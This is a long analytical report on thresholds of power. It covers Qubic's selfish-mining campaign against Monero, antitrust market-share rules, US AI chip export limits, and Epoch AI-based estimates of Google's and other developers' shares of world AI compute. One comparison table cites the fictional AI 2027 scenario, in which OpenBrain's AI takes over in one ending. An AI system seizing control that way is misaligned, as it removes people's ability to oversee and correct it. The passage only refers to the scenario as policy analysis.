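Monero is a currency that conceals who pays whom. In August 2025 Qubic, another blockchain network, had its miners mine Monero and announced a "51% takeover". It sold the Monero it earned to pay its miners bonuses and buy back its own token.

People disagreed about whether Qubic ever had a majority of Monero's hashrate. DL News' *Monero hashrate tug-of-war eases as Qubic loses 51% dominance* reported that Qubic had held a majority and lost it within about a week. BitMEX Research thought Qubic probably never had more than 51%, according to The Defiant. Without waiting for an answer, Kraken froze Monero deposits and several other exchanges suspended withdrawals.

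Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, later reconstructed what had happened. Monero's blocks don't show who mined them, so Lee and Kim combined records from Monero nodes, Qubic's instructions to its miners, data that Monero users had gathered, and keys Qubic published afterwards. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, or 23%. Its share exceeded half in some hours, but never reached 51% over a day or week.

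The hourly peaks are weak evidence of a majority by themselves. Monero adds about 30 blocks an hour, so a miner with 35% of the hashrate would find more than half of them in about 3% of hours by luck alone. Whether Qubic had a majority therefore depends partly on the period used to measure its share.

Qubic still did damage without a lasting majority. On September 14, it released a hidden branch that replaced 18 blocks and canceled 117 payments by ForkLog's count (*Monero Experiences Largest Block Reorganisation in 12 Years*, 2025). *Monero's Chain Reorg Reportedly Erases 118 Transactions* puts Qubic's hashrate at 2.11 billion guesses per second out of the network's 6.00 billion, which is about 35%.

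The campaign was also a rare test of selfish mining on a live network. Lee and Kim identified ten periods in which Qubic seemed to be withholding blocks. Its share of the hashrate in those periods averaged 28%, and γ was close to zero because its blocks tended to reach other nodes late. Eyal and Sirer's threshold at γ = 0 is one third, so Qubic should have lost money on average, and it did. Including the gaps between those periods, when the difficulty was lower, it earned 4.0% less than it would have from honest mining. Qubic's share was above a third in five of the ten periods, and in two of those it earned more than its share. In another it lost badly, apparently because its miners were poorly coordinated and competed with one another.

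Qubic may have had a motive other than mining rewards. Lee and Kim suggest that it gained publicity, or hoped to profit by weakening confidence in Monero. There is no sign in prices that this worked. Between August 1 and October 17, Monero's price fell by 1% and the price of Qubic's own token fell by 43%.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Nobody appears to have argued outright that half of the world's AI compute would give its holder the kind of power that half of Bitcoin's hashrate does. The closest link is in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026), which analyzes blockchains whose puzzle is multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic in AI models. One such blockchain, the Pearl Network, has launched. On such a blockchain, the same work on an AI chip can both answer a customer's query and help secure the ledger.

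Critics of the idea say that an attacker could pay for the attack by selling the AI output. Pass, who wrote the paper while consulting for Pearl Research Labs, replies that competition would already have driven down what that output earns. In his model, an attack costs half the value of the block rewards, as it does in a system like Bitcoin.

AI compute does work like votes on such a network, but a majority would give an attacker control of the payment ledger, not of what anyone's AI does. The attacker would need half of the hashrate securing that ledger, which could be much less than half of the world's AI compute. Suppose block rewards are worth a tenth of what customers spend on inference. With the overheads that Pass uses as an illustration, half of the hashrate would then equal about a sixth of the computing that inference requires.

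Other AI networks don't base voting power on compute. In Bittensor, a decentralized AI network, voting power depends on how many of the network's tokens a participant has staked, so someone could supply most of the chips and still be outvoted. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) found that in more than half of Bittensor's subnets, the separate markets that make up the network, fewer than 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake.

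The opinion piece in Fortune instead uses Bitcoin as a model for breaking up concentrated AI compute. It proposes an open network in which thousands of independent operators would contribute chips. Openness might not prevent concentration, since Bitcoin was open to everyone and one mining pool, GHash.io, still reached half of the hashrate.

The argument for a majority threshold assumes that compute adds up across its holders and that the side with more compute wins. Bitcoin's protocol makes both assumptions true. Honest miners need no alliance to combine their compute, because they all extend the same chain and a guess counts the same whoever makes it. Every node adopts the branch with the most work, so the losing side's blocks drop out of the accepted chain.

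AI has no equivalent of Bitcoin's rule that nodes follow the valid chain with the most work. If one company had 51% of the chips, the models trained on the other 49% would keep working, and nobody would have to switch to the leader's. Going from 49% to 51% would give the company slightly more compute and no new powers. A race to build some decisive AI system might still have a single winner. But a dishonest miner has to outrun all the honest miners together, whereas an AI developer whose rivals work separately only has to beat each of them. One half is too high a threshold for that kind of race, because a developer could win with 30% of the compute.

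Mining pools are a better analogy for the question of who controls the hardware. A pool operator directs machines that belong to other people, much as cloud tenants do. Miners can switch pools within hours, so GHash.io could offer to shrink by asking them to leave. AI companies usually rent under longer contracts, so a majority built on rented chips would probably last longer. Control might also be less complete, because, as Epoch AI notes, a developer may be unable to reassign some of the compute attributed to it to research.

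Spreading hardware among many owners doesn't guarantee safety. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) shows that bribing a majority of miners can be cheap when each miner is small, because most of the damage falls on others. Owners of AI chips could face a similar temptation, since each could rent to the highest bidder without much affecting the balance of power, even if together they gave one customer a majority of the world's compute.

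A brief majority may be more dangerous in AI than it was in the blockchain cases. Ethereum Classic's attacker could rewrite payments only while the rented machines were running. A company that held most of the world's AI compute for a few months could train a model with it and keep the model after its share fell.

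## Fractions fixed by law: competition rules and US chip export rules

Bitcoin's protocol makes half of the hashrate an important threshold. No such protocol determines when a company is too powerful, so judges and legislators have had to choose market shares as thresholds, which have ranged from 30% to 90% over the past 80 years. More recently, the US government has put percentages into its export rules for AI chips to keep most of the computing power in American or allied hands.

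### How courts and agencies chose their figures

The best-known figures come from a 1945 case against Alcoa, then the only American company making aluminum from ore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of the market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly not enough. These numbers, which lawyers often quote as a scale, came from measuring Alcoa's share in three ways. Alcoa had about 33% if recycled aluminum counted as competition and the metal Alcoa kept for its own factories did not count. It had 64% if both counted, and over 90%, the figure Hand adopted, if only new metal counted, including what Alcoa used itself. A compute share has the same weakness, since counting or excluding the chips a company keeps for its own models could move it across a threshold.

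The 30% figure comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Philadelphia Nat. Bank* (1963), which blocked a merger between two of the largest banks in Philadelphia. The merged bank would have had at least 30% of the area's commercial banking, and the combined share of the two largest banks would have risen from 44% to 59%. The Court declined to name the smallest share that would be too much, but was clear that 30% was too much. It also rejected the argument that Philadelphia needed a bigger bank to bring business to the area. Supporters of merging American AI companies to stay ahead of China make a similar argument.

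The judges in Alcoa were deciding whether a monopoly already existed. Merger law is meant to stop one from forming, so it can use a much lower market share. The 2023 merger guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission still use 30%.

European competition law treats a company as dominant if it has enough economic strength to act largely independently of competitors, customers and consumers. In 1991 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on AKZO, a Dutch chemical company accused of cutting prices to drive out a small British rival. According to the summary on BAILII, a free database of judgments, a 50% market share is in itself evidence of dominance, except in exceptional circumstances. BAILII also records that a lower EU court said the same of shares of 70% and 80% that year, in a case about the nail-gun maker Hilti.

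German law presumes that a company with 40% of a market is dominant. Until 2013 the threshold was one third. The law also presumes that up to three companies are dominant as a group if they together have 50%, or up to five if they together have two thirds. The five hyperscalers together have 71% of the world's AI compute, so they would meet that last test if a German authority treated world AI compute as a market. They could rebut the presumption by showing that they compete seriously with one another, which they could probably do at present.

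### What happens above the line

The German thresholds, the 50% in AKZO and the 30% for mergers are all rebuttable presumptions. An authority that proves the share doesn't have to prove harm at first. The company then has to explain why its share is misleading, and if it succeeds, the authority needs other evidence. In 1974 the US Supreme Court let a merger of coal producers stand despite their high shares, because one of them had already promised most of its remaining coal to customers. An owner of AI chips could make a similar argument if nearly all of them were out on multi-year leases.

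The EU's AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but lets the developer argue otherwise.

Competition law also sets few limits on how large a company may grow by itself. Merger rules apply only when one company buys all or part of another. EU law allows dominance but prohibits its abuse, and US law prohibits a monopoly only if the company gained or kept it by improper means. A company would not break any of these rules merely by ordering enough chips to hold 51% of the world's AI compute.

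Alcoa lost its case, but in 1950, 13 years after the government sued, a court declined to break the company up. By then the government had sold aluminum plants it had built during the war to two new competitors, Reynolds and Kaiser, which left Alcoa with about half of American capacity.

### Measuring a whole market

One company's share shows nothing about how its competitors divide the rest. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) includes them by squaring every company's percentage share and adding the results:

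HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to zero. Squaring market shares gives large companies extra weight, so one company with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four with 10% each add 400 in total. If companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab.

The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration. A merger is presumed illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market highly concentrated or creates a company with a market share above 30%.

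Published figures allow a rough calculation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for AI chips by owner. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts Google's share at roughly a quarter, which adds 625 points. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Google and the other four hyperscalers at 71%, which leaves 46% for the other four. They add 529 points if they split it equally, or 666 if they split it 20, 13, 9 and 4. The remaining 29% adds at most about 140 points, assuming that no other owner has more than 5%. The index is therefore roughly 1,150 to 1,450, which is moderately concentrated by US standards.

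An actor with 51% would contribute 2,601 points alone. Any share above about 42.4%, the square root of 1,800, puts the market over the threshold whatever the other owners hold. Between 2010 and 2023 the agencies used a threshold of 2,500, which a single owner reaches at exactly 50%, though this is presumably a coincidence.

Consolidation would trigger the merger rules much earlier. The *Compute Forecast* projects a 20% share for the leading company and 16% for Google's AGI work. Combining them would produce a 36% share and add 640 points, exceeding both limits while the combined company was still well short of half.

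The index is less useful for judging whether one actor could overpower the rest. If one company has 51% and a single rival has the other 49%, the index is 5,002. If 49 rivals have 1% each instead, it falls to 2,650. The second market is less concentrated, but the majority holder is probably safer there, because its rivals would have to form an alliance before they could resist it.

The result also depends on what counts as one holder. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025 and China 14%. Treating each country as a single owner gives an index of about 5,800, but that figure would be right only if the US government could direct the use of American companies' chips.

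### The AI Diffusion Rule's 50%, 25% and 7%

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It was meant to let AI chips spread to trusted users abroad while preserving America's technological lead. According to The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), orders of up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs needed no license. Large companies from the United States and 18 allies could apply for a trusted status that let them build data centers in most of the world, within three limits:

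- American companies could place no more than 50% of their AI computing power outside the United States.
- No company with the status could place more than 25% outside the United States and those allies.
- No company with the status could place more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

These were shares of each company's own computing power, not of the world's. BIS counted the chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, weighted by processing performance, and required a report every February and August. Companies can count their own chips, so this avoided the hardest problem with a world share, which is that nobody knows the world total. But because BIS counted only owned chips, an American company could have rented foreign-owned chips abroad without using up its allowance.

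The 50% limit would not have guaranteed the United States a majority of world compute. If all five hyperscalers had the status and moved as much compute abroad as the limit allowed, half of their 71% share would have stayed in the United States, or about 36% of the world total. The 25% limit would have kept about 53% in the United States and allied countries, so the rule protected a majority for the alliance as a whole. The five could have put up to about 5% of world compute in any single country outside the alliance.

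On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the limits, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that officials would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS objected to the rule's paperwork and its treatment of dozens of friendly countries as second-tier, but not to its goal, and promised to maintain American "global AI dominance". A copy of BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* from late August 2026 still contained all three percentages. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed most of the rule on November 19, 2026.

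The November rule uses an absolute amount rather than a share. Exporters need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million units of processing performance (roughly 760 H100 chips) to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies to remote customers, whoever owns the hardware. US export controls had not previously covered this kind of rental, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A limit on who uses compute is closer to the concern behind the majority threshold than a limit on who owns it.

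### Half of American sales

In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider allowing sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which it had previously refused by default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps total exports of each chip model to China and Macau at 50% of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States since the model went on sale, measured by processing performance.

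The 50% here is the ratio of Chinese to American purchases of a chip model. If American customers have received 100 units, China can have up to 50, so it gets at most a third of the two countries' combined purchases. The US advantage is larger across all chips because American companies can also buy newer models that fall outside the policy. The rule doesn't limit chips that China makes itself, so it cannot fix China's share of the world's compute.

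Other conditions protect American buyers more directly. A sale must not delay an American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers. BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. It did not explain why it chose 50% over 40% or 60%. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in the announcement (BIS, 2026) that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

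### The case for a democratic majority

Both export rules are meant to protect an American lead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the fullest argument for protecting it, but they want democracies to hold the lead together. They argue that countries that host compute can tax it, inspect it and decide who uses it, which gives those countries a say in how AI develops. Authoritarian governments could use AI to replace workers who might demand rights and to watch everyone else. Such governments also tend to hide failures, as the Soviet Union did before Chernobyl, which makes a serious accident more likely.

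Like Davidson and Hadshar, *The Compute Coalition* notes that a clear lead would ease the pressure to cut corners on safety. It asks only that democracies stay ahead, not that they hold a monopoly. *AI 2027* is less optimistic, since its fictional company OpenBrain keeps rushing even with half the world's compute. But a scenario is weak evidence against the argument, and *The Compute Coalition* may be right that a small lead is worse than a large one.

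The United States would struggle to hold such a lead alone. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity, and many Americans don't want data centers nearby. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the value of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries and found that a year's delay costs an American one about $550 million out of $10 billion. The United States ranks second of the ten, behind the United Arab Emirates, but would fall to fifth if its projects took a year longer. A lead that depends on quick grid connections could therefore disappear even if export rules stayed the same.

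Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also thinks keeping AI infrastructure on American soil is impractical because demand is growing too fast. Harithas is more worried that companies looking for cheap power and generous incentives often turn to countries that don't reliably share American priorities, and that each new site is another place from which chips could leak to China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have similar doubts about the Persian Gulf, where Iran hit three Amazon data centers in March 2026. They would rather spread construction across allies such as Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries. With India included, such a coalition would generate more electricity than China.

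The coalition might meet the condition in Tom Davidson's growth model, since the US National Security Strategy, quoted in *The Compute Coalition*, says the United States and its allies account for more than half of the world economy. However, Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose only a loose network whose members would not have to agree on every part of AI policy. Such a network is much less unified than the single decision-maker in the majority threshold, and probably much less dangerous. A democratic majority could still hide a concentration of power inside one member country or company. The paper acknowledges that AI could undermine democratic accountability, but a larger allied share of compute would do nothing to prevent that.

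Control of well under half of the world's AI infrastructure could also be dangerous. A country or bloc with even a single-digit share could do real harm by threatening to take it offline, as oil exporters can by cutting supply. The Diffusion Rule's 7% limit would have allowed the hyperscalers to give a country outside the alliance about that much.

### What changes between 49% and 51%?

An obvious objection to all these figures is that nothing changes abruptly at any of them. A company with 49% of the world's AI compute could do almost everything it could do with 51%. If 51% is dangerous, then 49% surely is too, and repeating this reasoning eventually leads to shares that nobody worries about. Governments have also changed their figures without any new discovery about markets. Germany raised the market share at which it presumes dominance from a third to 40%, and American agencies raised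 their HHI threshold from 1,800 to 2,500 and later returned it to 1,800.

This shows that the danger grows gradually, but a fixed threshold can still be justified. Driving becomes more dangerous as speed rises, and a speed limit tells drivers in advance what the police will act on and avoids arguments about whether a given driver was being careful. Similarly, a company that knew it would face inspection at 50% could plan for it, sell capacity or prepare its defense.

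A fixed line is also harder to argue against. A company about to cross one would have lawyers, political allies and probably a persuasive argument about national security. Officials who had to prove from scratch that the company was dangerous might fail, or take years to succeed. A presumption shifts the burden of proof to the company. Because crossing the line would only trigger scrutiny, a badly placed line would do less damage than one that triggered a breakup.

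The coalition argument is an additional reason to set the threshold at one half, and it does not apply to 30% or 40%. But it concerns what the other actors could do together, and one actor could become dangerous at a share far from one half.

A fixed threshold invites evasion. An AI company could stop at 49%, much as GHash.io settled on 39.99%, or rent chips through partners. The Diffusion Rule counted parents and subsidiaries together, which keeps a company from splitting its chips among subsidiaries, and a rule based on use rather than ownership would prevent more evasion. Measurement is a worse problem, because estimates of world compute are too rough to distinguish 49% from 51%. A legal threshold would need an agreed method of counting compute, and perhaps a lower threshold at which companies had to start reporting.

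### Thirty, fifty or seventy percent

A lower threshold catches more dangerous cases but produces more false alarms. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from a missed case, and p the probability that an actor at a given share is dangerous. Acting makes sense when pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + M). If missing a dangerous actor is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, officials should act once the probability exceeds 1%. Nobody has good estimates of p at different compute shares, so officials can't use the formula to set the threshold, but it shows why the threshold should depend on what happens to those who cross it.

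Three examples from the blockchain cases and *AI 2027* give a crude comparison.

| Case | Share | Outcome | 30% line | 50% line | 70% line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHash.io, June 2014 | Just over 50% | No attack seen | False alarm | False alarm | No alarm |
| Qubic, September 2025 | About 35% | Reversed payments | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| OpenBrain, August 2027 (fiction) | 20% | AI takeover in one ending | Missed | Missed | Missed |

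At a 30% threshold, false alarms would be fairly common. Up to three actors could exceed it at once, and Google is already not far below it. A false alarm would do little harm if it led to an audit. If it led to a ban on buying chips, it could slow down useful research or let a less careful competitor take the lead.

No company is near 50% of world AI compute now, and the main drawback of setting the threshold there is that it would be crossed too late. By then the leader would have as much compute as all its rivals combined, and those rivals would not actually be pooling theirs.

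At a 70% threshold, false alarms would be rare, but the rest of the world would have less than half as much compute as the leader. To match the leader, everyone else would need to pool their chips and run software about 2.3 times as efficient, which is about nine months of progress at the rate The AI Corner reports. Competition authorities can sometimes wait for evidence this strong because they can often fine a company or restore competition afterwards. That may not be possible with an actor that has used its compute to take political control.

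The speed of the industry also favors a lower threshold. Alcoa's case took eight years to reach Hand's judgment. If world AI compute grows as fast as the *Compute Forecast* projects, a case that began when a company reached 50% could end long after that share had stopped mattering. American law already sets different thresholds depending on the stakes. It uses 30% to question a merger and usually requires well over half to call a company a monopolist. A compute rule could do the same, requiring reporting at 30% and forcing sales, if it allowed that at all, only at a much higher share.

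## Google: measuring one company's share of the world total

A rule covering any company with 30% or 50% of world AI compute would probably apply to Google first, because Google owns the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates its holdings at about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Other reasonable ways of counting give shares of 21%, 10% or 8% for the company or the part of it that builds frontier models.

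### How Epoch AI builds the total

Epoch AI estimates how many chips a company has sold by dividing its chip revenue by the estimated average price, then converts the result to H100e. For the last quarter of 2024, it estimates that Nvidia sold 681,000 H100 and H200 chips, with a range of 580,000 to 797,000. Most of Google's compute is in tensor processing units (TPUs), its own AI chips, which it buys from its design partner Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs from Broadcom's revenue. Its figures for Amazon's chips rely on company statements, and its figures for Huawei's chips rely on analysts and the press. Epoch AI calls its own error ranges for Huawei "relatively unprincipled".

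The total covers data center chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei since 2022. It leaves out older chips, consumer graphics cards and Nvidia's unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. As Epoch AI notes, it also omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. These gaps make Google's share look too high, but probably not by much. Other owners would need to have 5 million uncounted H100e to bring Google's share down from 25% to 20%.

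Dividing the total among owners takes more guesswork, except for TPUs. Google rented them out but didn't sell them until 2026, so all 3.7 million H100e belong to Google. Nvidia says only that its four or five largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. To split that half, Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and checks them against what each company spends on equipment. Epoch AI attributes about 8% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Google through 2024 and 9% in 2025.

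Hyperscalers also pay perhaps 5% to 10% less per chip than other buyers, so their share of revenue understates their share of chips. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, the correction factor is (1 − hd)/(1 − d). With h at one half, this adds 3% to 6% to their chip counts. After this correction, Google has about 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips. Its whole fleet is between 4.25 and 5.85 million H100e, or 21% to 29% of the world total if that total is exactly 20 million.

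The same method produces the 71% share for the five hyperscalers. They own nearly 8 million of the roughly 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold, or about 60%. TPUs bring their total to about 11.5 million, and most of the rest comes from Amazon's own chips and AMD's. The 71% therefore depends heavily on what Nvidia says about its customers. Epoch AI starts the series in 2024, at 63%, because its TPU figures begin in 2023 and less than a year of them gives unstable shares. Owners outside the five have much smaller shares. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, has about 4%, and all Chinese customers together have just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

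These ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, but newer sales figures partly show what has happened since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in capacity to 2 million H100e. That is twice the capacity shipped in the previous quarter and 40% of all the capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. But some of these TPUs now belong to Anthropic, which ordered $21 billion worth. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to take 10% to 20% of the year's output.

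The world total has also grown. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the capacity sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that trend continued, the world bought around 9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. Google's share of those sales, including Nvidia chips, would be roughly a quarter, and its share in the previous quarter would be smaller. So Google's share of the installed stock has probably not risen in 2026, despite the record shipments.

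### Chips waiting to be switched on

Sales figures include a chip once its maker delivers it, often to a company that assembles servers. The chip still has to go into a server and then into a data center with enough power. CoreWeave used to take about three months to start earning money from hardware it received, and had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Some owners of Nvidia's GB200 waited much longer in early 2025 because the racks overheated.

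When the stock of chips grows this fast, even a short wait before they start running leaves much of the stock idle. If the stock multiplies by g each year and every chip waits L years, the fraction running is g^(−L). Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so a one-quarter wait would leave 3^(−1/4), or 76%, of it running, and a two-quarter wait 58%. The more detailed estimates are close to these figures, with about 16 million of the 20 million H100e (80%) running after a one-quarter wait and 12 million (60%) after two.

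Applying a typical wait to every chip can also give the wrong total if some chips wait much longer than others. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical case in which two-thirds of all chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start work immediately. If the stock had tripled to 20 million over that year, assuming a year's wait for every chip would put 6.7 million in service. The true figure would be about 11 million, because a third of the chips bought during the year would already be running.

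When a company adds chips quickly, a larger share of its chips is not yet running. Google's stock of AI chips grew 3.7-fold in 2025, from 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that 69% of it was running at the end of the year. That is 3.4 million H100e, or 21% of the world's operational compute, while Google held 25% of all chips sold. Dividing the chips Google had bought by the chips running worldwide would wrongly give 31%, which is above a 30% threshold.

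### What Google owns and what DeepMind uses

Google DeepMind, the division that builds the company's Gemini models, uses less than half of this. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. Some of that half is still DeepMind's by Epoch AI's definition, because Cloud sells Gemini to businesses. The other half runs consumer chatbots and DeepMind's research, but also advertising, search and maps. Epoch AI attributes 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half to DeepMind:

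0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Applying this share to 3.42 million operational H100e gives DeepMind 1.58 million. Both percentages are largely guesses, and the combined figure could be between 32% and 67%. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with the chief financial officer's statement, because adding the consumer chatbots would leave little or nothing for Google's other internal work.

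DeepMind's estimated 1.58 million H100e is 8% of the chips sold, 10% of those running if installation takes one quarter, and 13% if it takes two. Only the 10% uses the same delay for DeepMind and the world, because the DeepMind estimate already assumes about one quarter. With a two-quarter delay for both, DeepMind would have about 1.26 million H100e out of 12 million, or between 10% and 11%. Counting every chip sold, it would have about 2.3 million out of 20 million, or 11%. Installation delay therefore has little effect on DeepMind's share when it is applied to both numbers. How Google divides its chips matters more, since that alone could put DeepMind's share of operational compute anywhere from 7% to 14%.

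In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates for five frontier developers. The last column divides them by 16 million operational H100e.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of operational compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
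| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The evidence behind these rows varies in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its compute drew 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to H100e using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gave nearly the same result, 1.64 million H100e. Anthropic's figure starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. SpaceXAI's estimate has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are at two sites near Memphis that its parent company, SpaceX, describes in public filings.

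The five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of operational compute. Much of the rest was used for more routine work. Roughly half of Meta's AI chips, for example, are used to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Although five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, the five leading developers together don't use a majority of it. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind also overlap so much that a regulator could not be confident which of them a rule aimed at the largest user would cover.

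### Who controls a rented chip?

A chip that Google rents to Anthropic counts toward Google's share of compute owned and Anthropic's share of compute used. Both measures are valid, but adding Google's 25% to Anthropic's 7% would count some chips twice.

When Anthropic rents chips from Google, Google runs the data center and can cut off access, but Anthropic decides what the chips do and keeps its models if it has to leave. Losing access would still hurt Anthropic, because a customer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips can't easily find them elsewhere at short notice, while Google would get its hardware back immediately.

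Epoch AI's estimates give a rough idea of how much compute DeepMind would gain if Google evicted its other users. About 1.1 million H100e in the Cloud half does work unrelated to DeepMind, mostly for outside customers. If Google gave all of it to DeepMind, the division would have 2.7 million H100e, or 17% of the world's operational compute. If Google also gave DeepMind the AI chips it uses for search, advertising and everything else, DeepMind would have 21%. Google would lose its cloud revenue, face lawsuits and damage the businesses that pay for its chips. DeepMind's 10% share is therefore the better guide to its position in ordinary times, but a threshold meant to catch an actor that has stopped caring about revenue should use the 21%.

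Owners rent to direct competitors when the price is high enough. SpaceX has its own AI developer, yet in May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data center and part of another for $1.25 billion a month. Google was also due to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to rent 110,000 GPUs, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. Those chips don't count toward Google's share of ownership, although Google decides what runs on them.

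A developer has less control when a cloud company sells access to the developer's models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI neither owns nor rents. These chips may provide up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI uses directly, and OpenAI has received no share of the revenue since April 2026. Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total but includes similar capacity in Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for it. Including or excluding such capacity can change the estimate of a developer's compute by 10% to 25%.

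### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Every figure so far depends on the H100e, a unit based on the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. Eight-bit numbers are imprecise, but good enough for much of AI. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations per second, which equals 1 H100e. Nvidia's older A100 counts as 0.32 H100e, its GB200 as 2.53 and Google's TPU v5e as 0.20.

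A chip reaches its peak speed only if data arrives fast enough, which often doesn't happen during inference. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips have to read much of the model from memory. Large models are also spread over many chips, which must keep exchanging results. A count in H100e can therefore be far off for inference. For example, the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, rates only 0.15 H100e, but its memory is larger and faster than an H100's. Epoch AI considers the H100e most accurate for training, where the speed of calculation is usually the main limit.

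In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative, Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026), which also takes account of memory and communication between chips. The index uses Nvidia's GB300 as its unit and models agentic work, in which an AI system carries out a long task in many steps. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on this work, but only 2.5 times the peak speed. SemiAnalysis measured larger gaps, up to 65 times for a rack of GB300s under the most favorable conditions.

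Even an exact list of everyone's chips wouldn't establish Google's share of the world's compute, because the work a chip does also depends on how it is connected and used. Nexithon Technologies also reports that the same generation of Nvidia chip does about 1.9 times as much agentic work in groups of 72 with fast links as in groups of eight. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* explains that operators can get more work out of the same hardware by having some GPUs handle the part of a request that needs the most calculation and others the part that needs the most memory.

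Suppose one company owns a million H100s and another owns 400,000 GB300s. Each has a million H100e, half of their combined total. For agentic work, however, the second company has ten times as much capacity as the first, or 91% of the total. If one actor had only GB300s and everyone else had only H100s, just over 9% of the world's H100e would give that actor a majority of the inference capacity.

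Real fleets are mixed, so the distortion is smaller but still large enough to matter. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li (2026) reports that peak operations grew 2.6× over the same period. The average H100e could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agentic work at the end of the year as at the start. A company that bought most of its chips recently probably has a larger share of the world's inference capacity than of its H100e.

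The better measure depends on the danger. If the fear is that AI workers will replace soldiers and officials, inference capacity is the better measure because it determines how many copies an actor can run. The H100e is probably better for a race to train a decisive model.

Google's share depends mainly on its TPUs, which make up three-quarters of its compute. If Google's chips did half as much inference per H100e as the rest of the world's, its 25% share would fall to 14%. If they did twice as much, its share would rise to 40%. They would have to do three times as much for its share to reach 50%.

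## Nvidia and TSMC: making most new chips without owning the installed stock

No company owns a majority of the world's AI chips, but most new ones come from two companies that own hardly any. Nvidia designs more than half of the world's new AI compute, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of it. If a majority is dangerous, it matters whether the threshold applies to existing chips or new ones.

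### Who makes the new chips

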